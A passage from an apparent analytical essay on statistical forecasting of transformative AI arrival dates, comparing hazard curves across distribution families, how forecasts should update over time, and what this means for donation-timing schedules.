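| Gamma | 8.5 | 6.4 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Shifted Pareto | 7.4 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Loguniform | 0 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 7.2 |

At any time between years 5 and 20, the highest hazard is at most about 40% above the lowest. The curves stay this close because they all have the same cumulative hazard at year 10, and again at year 40, so a curve that starts low must catch up. The lognormal's hazard is less than half the Weibull's after one year but overtakes it after two and a half. The chance of arrival between October 2036 and October 2041, given none before, is 23% under the loguniform, 31% under the log-logistic and somewhere in between under the rest.

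At year 40 the hazards differ by a factor of two, and in the first year the hazard depends almost entirely on the choice of distribution family. The forecaster gave no information about either period beyond her two dates, so she has to check the ends of her curve some other way.

### The first year

She can start by making her own estimate of the chance that transformative AI arrives before October 2027. That chance is 1.7% under the lognormal, 9.0% under the Weibull and 10.1% under the gamma. If her own estimate is 5%, none of the seven curves matches it, and she should treat it as a third point to fit.

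A forecaster's answer may depend on how she puts the question. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, as Adamczewski shows, some respondents gave the probability that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2043, and their median answer was 50%. Others named the year by which they thought this had a 50% chance of happening, and about 85% of them chose 2043 or earlier. A forecaster who began with dates and then states a probability for next year may therefore give a lower figure than her dates imply. She can test this by also naming the date by which she thinks AI has a 5% chance of arriving.

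The lognormal's low chance of arrival in the first year also depends on starting the clock on the day of the forecast. Suppose she starts it in October 2021 instead, keeps the lognormal, and requires 50% by 2036 and 90% by 2066 given no arrival before October 2026. The fitted curve has σ = 0.94 and a median 12.3 years after its start. Its hazard in October 2026 is 6.5% per year, and the chance of arrival in the next year is 6.4% instead of 1.7%. For the following ten years the hazard stays between 6.5% and 7.1%. Starting the clock five years earlier therefore removes nearly all of the rise in the hazard, and an earlier start is more realistic because AI research began before her forecast.

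The start date can therefore be a third parameter. Moving it back by less than five years gives first-year chances between 1.7% and 6.4%, a range that includes the 5% she might state.

Some forecasters have a reason to start with a low hazard rate, perhaps because they know how long the next data centers take to build or think that a missing ability needs several years of work. They should put that belief into the curve explicitly. Coefficient Giving's report notes that its framework can easily accommodate someone who can see that AGI won't arrive in the next six years but has no idea after that. In the example forecast, if AGI can't arrive for six years and the chance by year 10 is still 50%, the annual chance in years 6 to 10 averages 16%. The low start of a lognormal is a much weaker claim, since its hazard passes half its peak after about a year.

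### The late years

The loguniform is the only curve in the table whose hazard rises between years 20 and 40. The rise comes only from its upper limit, which the forecaster never chose. Unless she is certain of arrival before 2083, her forecast doesn't support the rise, and 5.4% per year, the average her dates imply for years 10 to 40, is a safer figure for year 40 than the loguniform's 7.2%.

Formulas can give end dates that nobody believes. Li and colleagues recall that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data, and the curve became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

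A late rise in the hazard rate is legitimate when the forecaster's own dates require it, as they do when her 90% date is less than 3.32 times as far away as her median. It may also reflect something she expects to happen, such as the end of a long pause. But she should discard a rise that disappears once she allows for some chance of arrival after the limit.

### Whether the choice of curve matters

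Fitting another family of curves to the same dates shows whether a decision depends on something the forecaster didn't specify. For a project that takes five years to produce its benefits, like Toby Ord's book, the seven curves give a 24% to 32% chance that AI arrives first. Few people would start the project at 24% but not at 32%. For a two-year project, the range is 3% to 17%, so the choice of family matters more for short projects, although their risk is lower.

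Decisions that depend on the coming year are the most sensitive to the choice of curve. In Maresca's model, households have more incentive to save when the hazard is higher. If they held the example forecast, they would face a 1.7% chance of arrival in the first year under the lognormal and 9.0% under the Weibull. Two forecasters who agree on both published dates would therefore differ about fivefold in their immediate incentive to save.

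### Ten years without an arrival

Suppose transformative AI has not arrived by October 2036. If the forecaster has learned nothing else, she keeps her original curve, and her new median wait after t years is the u at which S(t + u)/S(t) equals one half. The table shows this wait after one year and after ten. The last column shows the result if she instead restarts the same curve every October.

| Curve | Chance of arrival in the first year | Median wait left after 1 year | Median wait left after 10 years | Chance of arrival within 10 years if she refits every October |
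|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 1.7% | 9.2 years | 10.7 years | 15% |
| Log-logistic | 2.5% | 9.3 | 10.0 | 23% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 0.2% | 9.0 | 10.8 | 2% |
| Weibull | 9.0% | 10.6 | 12.3 | 61% |
| Gamma | 10.1% | 10.9 | 12.5 | 66% |
| Shifted Pareto | 7.2% | 10.2 | 11.6 | 52% |
| Loguniform | 0% | 9.0 | 13.8 | 0% |

If AI hasn't arrived after ten years, all seven curves put it another 10 to 14 years away. A forecaster who says "ten years" in 2026 and "eleven years" in 2036 hasn't necessarily ignored the evidence, though people often mock such forecasts. Honestly updating a forecast this wide gives about that result.

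After one year without AI, the lognormal's median remaining wait falls from 10 years to 9.2, so the median date moves less than three months later. The Weibull's median remaining wait rises to 10.6 years, because its high early hazard makes even one such year informative.

### The same forecast every year

If the forecaster repeats "50% within 10 years, 90% within 40" every October and fits a new lognormal each time, the chance for the coming year is always 1.7%. That compounds to only 15% over a decade, though she gave 50%, because each refit drops the hazard from 3.9% to zero. With quarterly refits, the chance over the decade falls to 1.3%. With a loguniform, the chance is zero, because the earliest possible date is always 1.8 years away. The Weibull and gamma make the chance too high, because each refit restores their high initial hazard.

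The shifted Pareto comes close to 50%, but no family of distributions can make the yearly forecast consistent. If the chance of arrival within ten years is always one half, the chance of waiting more than 40 years is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%, but she puts it at 10%.

When a forecaster has news, she should refit her curve and compare that day's hazard under the old and new curves. If the hazard has jumped, the news should account for the jump.

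Starting the same curve again is correct in Li and colleagues' model of an intelligence explosion, as long as the curve is rescaled. They prove that the remaining time at any moment follows the original distribution, rescaled by the current rate of improvement. In their example, each doubling of capability raises the rate by about 31%, so the average wait falls from 19 months to 14.5 after the first doubling. The 90% range shrinks to about 8–24 months, but its top is still about three times its bottom. A forecaster in that world can keep reusing the shape if she shortens the scale with each doubling she sees. If she keeps forecasting 19 months while capability doubles, she makes the same mistake as the yearly refitter.

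The same paper gives a reason to report the median remaining wait instead of the mean. When the strength of the feedback is uncertain and might be barely enough for an explosion, the chance of waiting longer than t falls only in proportion to 1/t. The mean wait is then infinite, even among the cases where the explosion is certain to happen, while the median remains finite.

### What waiting alone should change

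Each year, Maresca's households update on the time that has passed without AI, which he calls "passive learning". Under active learning, which he leaves to later work, they would also count the breakthroughs that had happened. Counting breakthroughs can reverse the direction of the update. If AI needs three breakthroughs and one arrives this year, the hazard should rise, even though another year has passed without AI.

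Published forecasts mix both kinds of learning, and the formula for the remaining wait can help to separate them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. A year earlier, those dates were 2027 and 2031. Under a lognormal through the earlier dates, learning only that AGI hadn't arrived would have moved the median later by between eight months and two years, and the 25% date by between seven and fifteen months, depending on whether "by 2027" means the start or the end of that year. Waiting could therefore explain most of the median's move. The move in the 25% date looks too large for waiting alone, although rounding to whole years may account for some of it.

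Kokotajlo's record shows the opposite pattern. The AI Futures Project lists his median as 2027 from late 2022 until January 2025, with some variation in how he described the milestone. Although his median stayed the same, the average hazard needed to reach 50% by mid-2027 rose from about 15% per year to 28% over that period. Something other than the passage of time must have persuaded him that AI was coming faster.

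Surveys can hide such changes too. AI Impacts asks some of its respondents for the chance of a milestone within 10 or 20 years of the survey, so each round covers different calendar years, as Adamczewski points out. If respondents gave identical answers in 2016 and 2023, the forecast would look stable even though every date in it had moved seven years later.

FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares the forecasts of researchers and forecasters who have published at least two. Over 2025, only Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours moved his forecast earlier. Between January and April 2026, everyone who updated moved theirs earlier. The post says that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their updates, and that someone who can should update now.

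That principle applies to probabilities, and it needs care with median dates. Under the example lognormal, the forecaster can be 98% sure that next October she will move her median date later, because she will do so unless AI arrives first. Her probability that AI arrives by 2036 will then fall from 50% to 49.2%. In the other 1.7% of cases it will rise to 100%, so the average is still 50%. A median that usually drifts slightly later is therefore consistent with good forecasting. But if she expects her median to be much earlier by spring, she has a reason to change it today.

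### Two donation schedules

In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), Dickens modelled donors who pay for AI safety research and must decide once a decade how much of their money to spend. The date of AGI follows a lognormal, and moving its median changed the schedule a great deal:

| Median date of AGI | Recommended spending |
|---|---|
| 10 years away | 5% a year in the first decade, then 1–2% a year if AGI hasn't arrived |
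| About 2050 | A peak of 3% a year |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% a year |

Spending peaks near the median date and then declines, probably partly because a lognormal as wide as most AI forecasts has a falling hazard by then. Research the donors have already paid for would also make further research less valuable, so the curve alone doesn't explain the decline. Dickens tried only the lognormal in 2021, and a distribution with a rising hazard might well have kept spending higher for longer.

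Five years later, Dickens tried two families of distributions in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines* (2026), where he asks how quickly to empty a charitable fund that he filled with money from a technology startup. He assumes that the money won't matter after the singularity, his term for the arrival of world-changing AI, and that he would like to give equal amounts each year until then. If he knew the singularity was five years away, he would give 20% of the original fund each year. If he knew it was ten years away, he would give 10%. When both are equally likely, he applies each plan to half the fund, so he gives 15% of the original fund a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more.

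With a full timeline distribution, the share of the original fund for year T is

Σ pₙ / n, summed over n = T, T + 1, …

where pₙ is the chance of arrival in year n. Dickens set the median at seven years and compared a lognormal with a Pareto that has a minimum of three. Both schedules start at around 20% and then decline. The Pareto's gives more at the beginning and falls off quickly, and the lognormal's spreads the donations more evenly.

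A Pareto with those two numbers has α = 0.82. Half of its probability lies between years 3 and 7, and the giving rates for those dates are 14% to 33% a year. Its hazard jumps from zero to 27% per year at year 3, which would fail the first-year check. After the early dates pass, the remaining probability is spread over decades, with the 90% date at year 50, so the donations shrink.

For the example forecast, the same rule spends 15% of the fund in the first year under the lognormal and 21% under the Weibull. In the second year it spends 13% under the lognormal and 12% under the Weibull. The first-year gap comes from the Weibull's 9.0% chance of arrival in that year, since the rule sets aside 9.0% of the fund to spend at once.

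The far tail barely affects the schedule, because the rule divides each probability by the length of the wait. Moving one percentage point of probability from year 50 to year 500 lowers the first year's donation by 0.02% of the fund, while moving one point from year 10 to year 1 raises it by 0.9% of the fund. A donor who follows this rule should therefore focus on the first few years of the forecast, and needn't worry that the Pareto's average wait is infinite.

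Dickens advises recalculating before each donation, partly because the distribution changes as time passes without a singularity. Each recalculation has to take the original probabilities of the remaining dates and divide them by their total. In his example, the singularity is equally likely to come in five or ten years. A donor who reaches the end of year 5 without one knows that it is five years away. She has a quarter of the fund left and gives 5% of the original amount a year until it is gone. If she instead assumes every year that the singularity is equally likely to be five or ten years off, she gives 15% of whatever remains each time. At the end of year 10, when her original forecast made the singularity certain, she still has a fifth of the money.
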